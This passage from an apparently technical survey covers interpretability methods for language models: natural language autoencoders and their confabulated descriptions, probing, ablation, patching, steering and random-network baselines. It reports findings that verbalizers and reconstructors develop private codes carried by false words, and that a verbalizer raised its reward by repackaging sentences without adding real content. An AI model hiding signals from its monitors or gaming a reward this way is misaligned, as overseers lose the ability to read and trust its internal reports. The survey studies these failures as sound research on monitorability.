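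In practice the extra clause will shift the reconstruction a little, and the score will improve if the shift is towards the original state. A false clause can cause that shift as well as a true one. If the verbalizer wrote "estimating the reader's social class" for these states and no others, the reconstructor would learn to associate the phrase with them, and the false clause would improve the score. The warm start and the penalty make this unlikely for familiar words because they keep the verbalizer close to the style of Claude's summaries, but those summaries are themselves guesses.

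Good reconstruction evidently doesn't require plausible descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave one natural language autoencoder (NLA) for the open model Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on implausible descriptions. It ended with a fraction of variance explained of 0.68, and a language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible. A standard NLA ended with 0.70 and 7.6%, the latter down from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning.

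Denamganaï then tested whether a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B can distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor R rebuilds a state from each candidate description c, and the description's score is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt state and the real one, cos(R(c), h). This test favours the NLA, because a human reader has neither the real state nor the reconstructor's training.

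Over 40 conversations, the NLA's own description reconstructed the hidden state better than descriptions of eight other conversations in all 320 comparisons. For a harder test, another model rewrote each description to make one, two or four claims false while keeping nearly all the words the same. The original did better than these altered versions in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the number of changed claims. With one changed claim, the rate was 60.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

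In one conversation, the description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. A rival description changed only "trademark" to "copyright". On average, changing one word turns the state rebuilt from the description by about 1.6 degrees. The rebuilt state is already 22 degrees away from the real one, and the turn is almost at right angles to that error, so it barely changes the distance. A rival with one false claim increases the error by 0.06 degrees on average, and a description of a different conversation increases it by about 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, so the score penalises it about thirty times as much as one false claim.

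### Details that hardly affect the score

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, had found much the same a few months earlier by changing claims one at a time. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score was 0 if the rebuilt state matched the real one no better than it matched an unrelated state, and 1 if the match was perfect. The unedited descriptions averaged 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the claims, and by more than 0.02 for only 4.2%.

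Yet the score does depend on what the descriptions say. It stayed at 0.75 after a paraphrase and fell to 0.04 when Dingeto masked all the content words. So the words together convey the gist of the text, and most individual details contribute little. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method is insensitive. In a related check, the state was known to encode a topic, but the method detected it only 28% of the time. Descriptions also tend to repeat themselves, so a detail changed in one place may survive elsewhere in the same description.

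This may help to explain the confabulations. Probes recovered specific facts from single states about a third as well as they recovered the gist, after correcting for chance. Dingeto concludes that many details are missing from the states, although a probe can also fail to find details that are present. If the details are missing or just hard to extract, a verbalizer that has learned to write specific-sounding text will have to invent them, and inventing them will barely lower its score.

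Dingeto found a second problem in small transformers trained on stories built from a template. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror, and changing "market" lowered the reconstruction score by 0.10. The reconstructor was relying on a false word, which had presumably become a signal for something else about the state. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes like this in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor mostly didn't respond to the code words but still relied on true claims.

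The paraphrase tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could miss such a code, because a good paraphrase of "at the market" still puts Mia in the wrong place. These tests are better at ruling out codes that depend on exact wording or order. It is less clear whether NLAs for large models use false content as a code, since Dingeto's own audit found that the Qwen reconstructor depends on very few specific claims.

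### Better reconstructions with more false claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text, leaving out claims about the target's computation and predictions of later text. At the end of training, 78% to 84% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For four NLAs released by Anthropic, the share was 76% to 93%.

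The number of false or unsupported claims and the number of writing defects both rose with the FVE during training. The FVE had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that averages the two. This is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because any two quantities that rise over training will correlate, and partly because the index does not separate falsehood from bad writing. The confabulated share of the descriptions, measured by claims or by length, rose by up to 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a flat rate, possibly because they studied different models and used a different judge. Neither study found that false claims declined as reconstruction improved.

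The descriptions nevertheless became more useful. Lek and colleagues paired similar sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a language model a question that the two answer differently. The model saw a description of either the right sentence or its partner. After the warm start, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. A few hundred training steps later, it was three to eleven times as probable. So the descriptions carry some specific information, even if many of their claims are false.

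One of their examples shows how this can happen. For a text saying that Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA produced several candidates for the real name, including "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is giving someone's real name, and the last two surnames look like distorted versions of "Grizzell".

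The high rate of false claims also complicates Denamganaï's test, which assumes that the NLA's own description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims made by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were not supported by the text. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. Any such comparisons would move the result towards 50%, so the test may understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones.

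### Attempts at a remedy

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction error. If states have length one and μ is the average of the states that fit a description, the best possible guess has an expected error of 2 − 2‖μ‖, which depends only on that average. Suppose a state is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average is zero both before and after. The error is therefore 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

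Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state together with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between right and up, "horizontal" settles which it was, and the verbalizer gets credit. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support:

| Target model | Released NLA | Standard NLA, retrained | Flow-NLA |
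|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones and had fewer writing defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't check whether a claim is true either. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the objective.

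Dingeto tried several remedies that failed. One was to reward the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose, but the audit found no more such claims than before, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and repackage sentences. Using a judge to pick the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%. Training the target to make its states resemble their own reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that probes could previously read.

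The remedy that did help, Dingeto's RECAP, also changes the target. It adds linear probes while the target is training and penalises the target whenever the probes can't read certain chosen facts from a hidden state. In the synthetic stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, RECAP worked only in part. Fresh probes could read the chosen words reliably, but when the verbalizer named one, it was right 44–46% of the time, compared with about 6% without RECAP. The probe is therefore the better way to check whether such a word is in the state.

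RECAP also lacks much of what makes NLAs attractive. Researchers have to choose the facts in advance, and they can't apply the method to a finished model without training it further. If later training doesn't include the probes, most of the benefit fades within a few hundred steps.

Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to rank true descriptions above false ones, but has not tested this. Researchers could label claims about the input as true or false by checking the text, but they would need another way to label claims about what the model intends or is computing.

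## Changing the hidden state and watching the output

Reading information from a hidden state cannot establish that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state partway through a run, let the later layers finish, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. The swaps of lens vectors and the edited NLA descriptions were interventions of this kind. Most other interventions are versions of ablation, patching or steering.

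### Three ways to edit a state

Suppose d is a direction of length one that may track some concept. Ablation removes the differences between states along d. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ)ᵀd) d

where μ is the average state. Afterwards every state has the same, average projection on d. If the output gets worse, the network needed the variation along d at that layer and position. Some researchers set the projection to zero instead, which can do unrelated damage. If the projection normally lies between 38 and 42, zero is far outside anything the later layers ordinarily receive.

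Patching replaces part of a state with its value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write a patch from prompt A into prompt B as

h′_B = h_B + (p_A − p_B) d

Here p_A and p_B are the projections of the two states onto d. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the entire state, so h′_B = h_A. If the output for B moves towards the output for A, the patched part carries at least some of the difference between the two prompts.

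Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the hidden state, h′ = h + αd, to test whether moving the state along d can change the output. It doesn't need a second run. But the researcher has to choose α, and a large value can move the state further along d than any real text would.

### Patching the state at "Jordan"

To find out where a network holds Jordan's sport, we could compare "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" (run A) with "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" (run B). The numbers in this example are invented, and we again assume that each word is one token.

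1. Run A and save the state at "Jordan" after every layer.
2. Start run B, and after some layer replace the state at "Woods" with the saved state from the same layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run and record the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "golf".
4. Repeat this for other layers and for the other positions in the prompt.

Suppose the logit difference is 6 in run A and −4 in run B. A patch that raises it to 5 in run B closes 9 logits of the 10-logit gap between the runs, or 90%.

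If Nanda's account of factual recall is right, the result should depend on which layer we patch. Before the first layer, the patch only turns the name into "Tiger Jordan", which should raise the probability of "basketball" less than the full name would. After the middle layers, the state contains the facts the MLPs have looked up, so patching it should switch the answer. After the late layers, attention has already copied the sport to the end of the prompt, so a patch at the name is too late and only a patch at "of" should work.

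A switch to "basketball" after patching Jordan's hidden state into the prompt about Woods would show that the state carries enough of the difference between the two men to change the answer. It would not show which part of the state changed it, because the patch also transfers Chicago and other information about Jordan. Researchers can narrow this down by patching only along a proposed direction for sport and checking that the answer to "played for the city of" stays the same. They can also replace Woods with Ernie Banks, who played baseball in Chicago. Because Banks and Jordan share a city, the city cannot explain a change in the answer.

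### Removing what a probe can read

Ablation is a direct way to check whether decodable properties affect the model's output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on BERT's hidden states, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until the probes did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned states to the part of BERT that predicts words. Without any removal, BERT got 94% of the words right, since the words were visible in the input.

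The control was to remove the same number of random directions. The last two columns give word prediction accuracy after each kind of removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
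| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between how accurately a probe reads a property and how much removing that property harms the model's output (magnitude about 0.09, p = 0.87). For example, probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did no harm. They concluded that being able to decode a property doesn't indicate that it is important.

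The phrase boundaries are better evidence for that conclusion than the correlation is. Raw accuracies are hard to compare across properties, because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities but only 11% for grammatical relations. If we subtract this baseline from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the damage rises to about 0.77. Both correlations are weak evidence, because they are calculated from only six properties.

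The result for grammatical relations is also weaker than it looks, because the procedure removed up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in each state, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. For the two part-of-speech properties, random removal did much less damage than the procedure did, which is good evidence that BERT uses them.

Elazar and colleagues ran a second control for information that the procedure removes by accident. They gave the property's labels back to the network and retrained its last part. This restored the original accuracy for every property except grammatical relations, for which accuracy reached only 74%.

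Even the harmless removal of phrase boundaries covers just one stage of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to guess masked words from their context, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 to 0.4.

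### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Researchers often steer with a direction they found by probing. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns is a reason to doubt that this works well, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested it on three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a whole family of directions,

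w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average states of the two classes, such as true and false answers, and Σ_W is the covariance of the states within a class. A small λ reduces the weight of directions in which states of the same class vary a lot, which helps to separate the classes. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the plain mean difference Δμ.

Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared all directions at the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences. For both truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best when λ was near τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference, Δμ. But Δμ itself was a poor probe, with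 an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering direction lay closer to Δμ than the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

How much worse a probe steers than Δμ depends on the concept. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the effect of Δμ on the models' preference for true answers. The best probe for sentiment steered about as well as Δμ. An intermediate direction did 27–56% better still, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the steering prompts resembled the texts used to fit the probe.

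Steering along the mean difference could work partly because it changes other concepts too. In the earlier example with sport and city, the states of basketball players differ from the rest along the pattern (1, 0.8), so steering along the mean difference would add 0.8 units of Chicago for every unit of basketball. If both affect the measured behaviour, the direction looks more powerful than it would if it changed only basketball. Comparing directions at the same side effect on neutral text doesn't rule this out, and Sadeghi and Becker caution that directions matched in this way may still disrupt the task to different degrees.

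Decodability is still related to steering. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) steered six models with mean differences from 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They divided the squared distance between the two class averages by the variance within the classes. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' multiple-choice answers. So concepts with well-separated states tend to be easier to steer, although for any one concept the best probe's direction may be the wrong one to steer along. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their result is a correlation, and that a third factor could produce both the separation and the steering effect.

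### Steering against random directions

Almost any large change to a hidden state will alter a model's output somehow, so the usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while the model answered 617 new questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest steering towards "correct", and 61% with the strongest steering the other way. Over the same range, a random direction shifted the error rate by −0.8 percentage points, and a direction at right angles to the probe's shifted it by −0.3. Across six models, the effect of the probe's direction was between 2.8 and 10.0 points.

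These controls rule out a generic disturbance as the cause of the change in output. But they are less independent than they seem, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the probe's direction. A harder test would use the direction of another decodable property, such as how cautious an answer sounds.

A successful intervention shows that changing the state in this way changes the output on prompts like those tested, but it doesn't show that the direction is correctly labeled. Cho and colleagues call theirs a correctness direction, but when they applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to three other datasets, the AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.66. On a fourth, HaluEval, it was below chance, and the direction from a probe trained on HaluEval was nearly unrelated to the TruthfulQA direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. They tested steering only on TruthfulQA.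 The direction may therefore have more to do with resisting popular misconceptions than with being correct. In instruction-tuned models, probes trained on several datasets at once transferred much better, but Cho and colleagues did not test whether steering transfers.

They also report that erasing the direction reduced probes' detection of correct answers to chance in five models. This shows only that the probes could no longer find the signal. Showing that the models need it would require erasing the direction and measuring the models' answers.

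Srivastav's results on language are much stronger. In the 24-layer model Qwen 3.5-2B, the direction that best separated English from Chinese sentences could switch the language of the reply. Steering an English prompt at layer 18 made 99.4% of the reply's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random pushes of the same length. In one example with a smaller Llama model, steering switched the reply from Spanish to English, but the model still refused the harmful request.

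Without intervention, replies to Chinese prompts were 89% Chinese. Ablating the language direction in the early or middle layers left this figure unchanged, although steering towards English already worked in the middle layers. Ablation had a large effect only at the last layer, where it reduced the share to 17.6%. The direction could therefore influence the output at layers where it wasn't necessary for replying in Chinese, perhaps because later layers could recover the language from other directions or from the states at other positions. After the last layer, there are no more layers to recover it, and the edit acts almost directly on the scores of Chinese words.

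A random control can also show that an apparent success does not depend on the chosen direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly but could sometimes answer correctly, this steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers in the three models, while steering in a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each figure comes from only 33 to 71 questions, but the results suggest that the right and wrong answers were nearly tied, so any push could change which one the model gave.

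### A direction that reads well and controls little

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a distinction from behavioural economics between losses that exist only on paper, after which people tend to take more risk, and settled losses, after which they tend to take less. They built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled. The direction separated the two kinds of prompt on new examples, including some written by another model.

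Next, they asked the model how much it would bet, between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. An increase of one standard deviation along the direction went with a bet 84 francs higher. After they controlled for the topic, the amount at stake and other features of the prompts, the difference fell to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero. These features could be a common cause of both the higher position along the direction and the larger bets.

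Steering confirmed that the connection was weak. A direction that controls risk-taking should raise bets when pushed one way and lower them when pushed the other. Instead, average bets rose slightly in both cases, by 12 francs for the negative push and 7 to 15 francs for the positive ones, and the median change was always zero. Many replies also lacked the two numbers the prompt asked for, so some of the small average changes could come from misread answers.

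The model may still use information about whether a loss is settled. Walsh and Barkett also asked it to classify each prompt as "realized" (settled) or "paper" (unsettled). Even the strongest edit they tried in this test raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%, though the prompts had some formatting errors. An edit that barely changes the model's answer about the concept may not have changed the concept much. They also edited only the last token position, and the model could have used the information at earlier positions.

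### Why some directions have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a way to diagnose such failures. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability P of words that belong to it. Let r be 1 for these words and 0 for all others, and let J be the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits. For a small push v, the change in P is approximately

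ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

- Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how much the push changes the relative scores of words at all.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when the concept's words have half the probability, but only about 0.03 when they have 0.1%.
- Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others.

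Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, pushing towards a concept could make its words less likely. The product of the factors is, by definition, the effect of a small push, so these figures mostly confirm that the approximation still holds for pushes of realistic size.

Capacity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, which is about 1% of the dimensions. Most directions in a hidden state therefore have little effect on the next words. The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

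In one example, Shafran and Geva added a direction for "green" at different positions in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last position had more than three times the capacity of the earlier ones, but the alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". By the same approximation, steering at "green" raised the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as steering at the last position. A researcher who tried only the last position would have underestimated how much the direction can affect the answer.

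Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. These probes steered better than ordinary ones, by 17% in one model and up to 118% in another. Their median accuracy at detecting the concept was lower, but it fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on directions that help predict the label but hardly affect the output.

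### Broken states and compensating layers

An edit can combine values that never occur together in an ordinary run. The later layers learned to process ordinary states, so their response to such a combination may reveal little about how the network normally works. Srivastav saw an extreme case at the last layer of Qwen, where even weak steering produced almost entirely Chinese text but the model often repeated itself. This output would score well on a measure that only counts Chinese characters. Checking that the text is still fluent can catch such failures, but not an edit that produces fluent text through computations the network doesn't normally use.

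The network can also compensate for an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied language models recalling facts and found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to compensate. The paper also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely word. If an ablation has already reduced that score, these layers might compensate by lowering it less.

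Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit for "basketball", and the later layers add 1.5 more than usual when that layer is ablated. The logit drops by only 0.5, so the layer looks unimportant. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence of unimportance than it appears, for both layers and directions. To measure the layer's direct contribution, one can hold the later layers' outputs at their original values.

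### A patch through an unused route

Makelov and colleagues found a subtler problem, in which a patch changes the output exactly as intended although the network doesn't ordinarily use the patched direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden state and output are

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so in practice only the third affects the output.

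Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction d = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their projections onto d are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The patch therefore adds (4/√2)d = (2, 2, 0), which gives the state (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, but h₃ is still 1. The patch took the difference between the runs in h₁, which has no effect on the output, and added part of it to h₂, which is normally 0.

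The effect disappears if we patch both h₁ and h₂ in full from the other run. This gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 on sentences like Munigety's about Mary and John, which the model has to complete with the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from research on causal abstraction, to train a direction in the values inside this MLP so that patching along it would reverse the model's preference. Patching along this direction reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7% on average, while patching everything inside the MLP increased the lead by 8%.

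At least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP have no effect on what it adds to the residual stream. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in these disconnected dimensions and patched along the rest, the reduction in the lead fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream reduced the lead by 141%, enough to put the wrong name ahead on average, and by 128% without its disconnected part.

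In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects good directions. In the small network, everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) is the right direction, because h₃ carries the input to the output. But removing the part of it that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and in their calculation, patching along that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so (0, 0, 1) would count as an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' standard.

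The output of 1.8 comes from patching along the right direction without first rescaling it to length one. Rescaling is the normal procedure, and it brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes it. However, the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 with rescaling, and without it gives 2.6, which is better than the right direction's 1.8. So with or without rescaling, the test fails to single out the suspicious direction in the network that was meant to illustrate the problem.

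Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, because patching inside MLPs made the model output the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases. They often see success rates around 85% in their own work, so they count this result as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three components with an effect of this size would together reliably change the answer.

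The deeper disagreement is about what an intervention should find. Wu and colleagues count a direction that controls the output as a discovery about the network, whether or not the network uses it on ordinary inputs. That is reasonable if the aim is control, but the comparison with the full MLP is hard to dismiss if the aim is to explain how GPT-2 normally completes these sentences. Patching the whole MLP gives the rest of the network exactly what this MLP would have computed for the other prompt, and the model still assigns the correct name a higher probability.

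Makelov and colleagues concede that calling one route in the copying network real and the other unused is partly a matter of description, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden state swaps the two directions. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the values inside the MLP with those in the residual stream, which the network computes separately.

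## Tests on random networks and networks whose workings are known

Makelov and colleagues had built their copying network themselves, so they could tell that the patch took an unused route. Nobody knows the workings of a trained language model that well. But researchers do know what a reading method should return when they run it on a network that has learned nothing, or on one whose workings they know because they built it or searched it completely.

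### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses of the time found spots in its brain that significantly predicted emotional situations. These analyses tested each of the thousands of small volumes in a brain scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will produce about 500 false alarms.

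*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any full analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It collects many examples from networks with random weights. Probes decoded properties from these networks, SAEs found features that looked meaningful, and causal methods found algorithms the networks supposedly carried out. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, could still look plausible after researchers randomised the weights.

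In the paper's own small example, several directions in the hidden states of a BERT model with random weights correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, as it would have in the dead salmon fMRI study. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the states do contain information that predicts sentiment.

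### What a random network contains

A network with random weights still gives each word its own fixed vector. Suppose these vectors have length one and 768 entries, as many as a BERT state, and we average them over a 20-word sentence. The projection of this average onto the vector for "awful" is about 1/20 = 0.05 if the sentence contains the word once, and about 0 if it doesn't. The other words add noise with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√(20 × 768) ≈ 0.008. The signal is about six times as large as the noise, so a linear probe could pick out negative reviews from untrained vectors.

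Random layers then scramble these vectors, but they don't necessarily destroy any information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different hidden states to different inputs. The hidden states of a random network therefore still encode its input, so we should expect to decode some information from them.

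To find out what training has added, researchers can compare a probe's score with its scores on many random networks of the same design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. If k out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are just enough to reach p < 0.05. The paper used 100 and tried three tasks.

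- **Sentiment:** every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech:** only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations of places:** here the random versions of the small model Pythia-160M kept their trained embeddings, from which a probe could already predict latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the network the difference was clear.

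The small dataset may partly explain the sentiment result, since each probe learned from only 900 examples of 768 numbers each. More data might separate the trained network from the random ones. A layer that fails the test can still contain the property, because failing means only that the test didn't show that training made the property easier to read there.

The choice of which weights to randomise determines what the comparison measures. Randomising all the layers but keeping the trained embeddings isolates the layers' contribution, and randomising a single layer isolates the contribution of that layer.

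Other methods need this baseline too, although the expected result differs. An activation oracle trained on the states of a random network could learn to recover nearby words, because the states encode them. If it answered questions equally well on the random and trained networks, it would probably be relying on the text. With the Jacobian lens, even some interventions should work on a random network, because a word's lens vector is constructed to make that word more likely. But there is no reason to expect that replacing "spider" with "ant" would make a random network answer "6", the number of legs an ant has.

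### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the most thorough check of this kind on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
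- the model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, both with and without its trained embeddings
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent embedding

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in a hidden state, with 32 active at a time, and learned from 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and tested the labels with the fuzzing score. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random networks scored lower than trained ones at the smallest model size, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

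One explanation is that text is already sparse, since each passage involves only a few of all possible words and topics. Suppose the input vectors have the form x = Dz, where D is a dictionary of directions and z has only a few active entries. A random matrix W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z

This is the same sparse z with a different dictionary, so an SAE may be able to find it in either case. Its features would then be real and their labels correct, but they would describe the input and would not result from the transformer's training. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random non-linear layers make their inputs sparser. They don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

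Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, which was how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers encode more abstract concepts, while features in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens even in late layers. So good label scores don't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned, though Heap and colleagues do not deny that SAEs find more in trained networks. Earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of chess models had found clear differences between trained and random weights. In chess, useful concepts such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the way that words are, so a random network may have less structure to pass on from its input.

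### Networks built from a known program

A method that finds nothing in random networks may be unable to find anything at all, so it also needs to be tested on networks whose workings are known. Tracr, a compiler from researchers at Google DeepMind, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programmer knows every variable and where the compiler put it, and can therefore check whether a method finds the right variables in the right places. However, compiled networks are unusually tidy because each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. InterpBench, a later collection, addresses this by containing small transformers trained to follow known programs internally, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models.

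A known network can also show why a method fails. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If we set B to 0, the output is still correct for every input, so A alone seems to explain the network. B alone seems to explain it equally well, since we could set A to 0 instead. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between them, because they are symmetrical.

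A different intervention shows that both A and B affect the output. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which would not happen if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. We know which interventions to try here because we know how the network works, but in a large model, finding them is much of the problem.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

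Setting A to the value it would have on another input is an interchange intervention, a patch whose result can be predicted from an algorithm. Interchange interventions are the main tool of causal abstraction, a theory of when a network carries out a given algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for the field and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to what happens inside a model.

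Suppose a network receives four symbols and has to output "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes L, whether the first pair matches, then R, whether the last pair matches, and outputs "yes" if L and R are equal. For the input AABC, L is true and R is false, so the output is "no". For DEFF, L is false. If we replace the value of L in the run on AABC with its value from DEFF, both variables are false and the algorithm outputs "yes".

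To test the network, researchers do the same with the part of its hidden state that supposedly holds L. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

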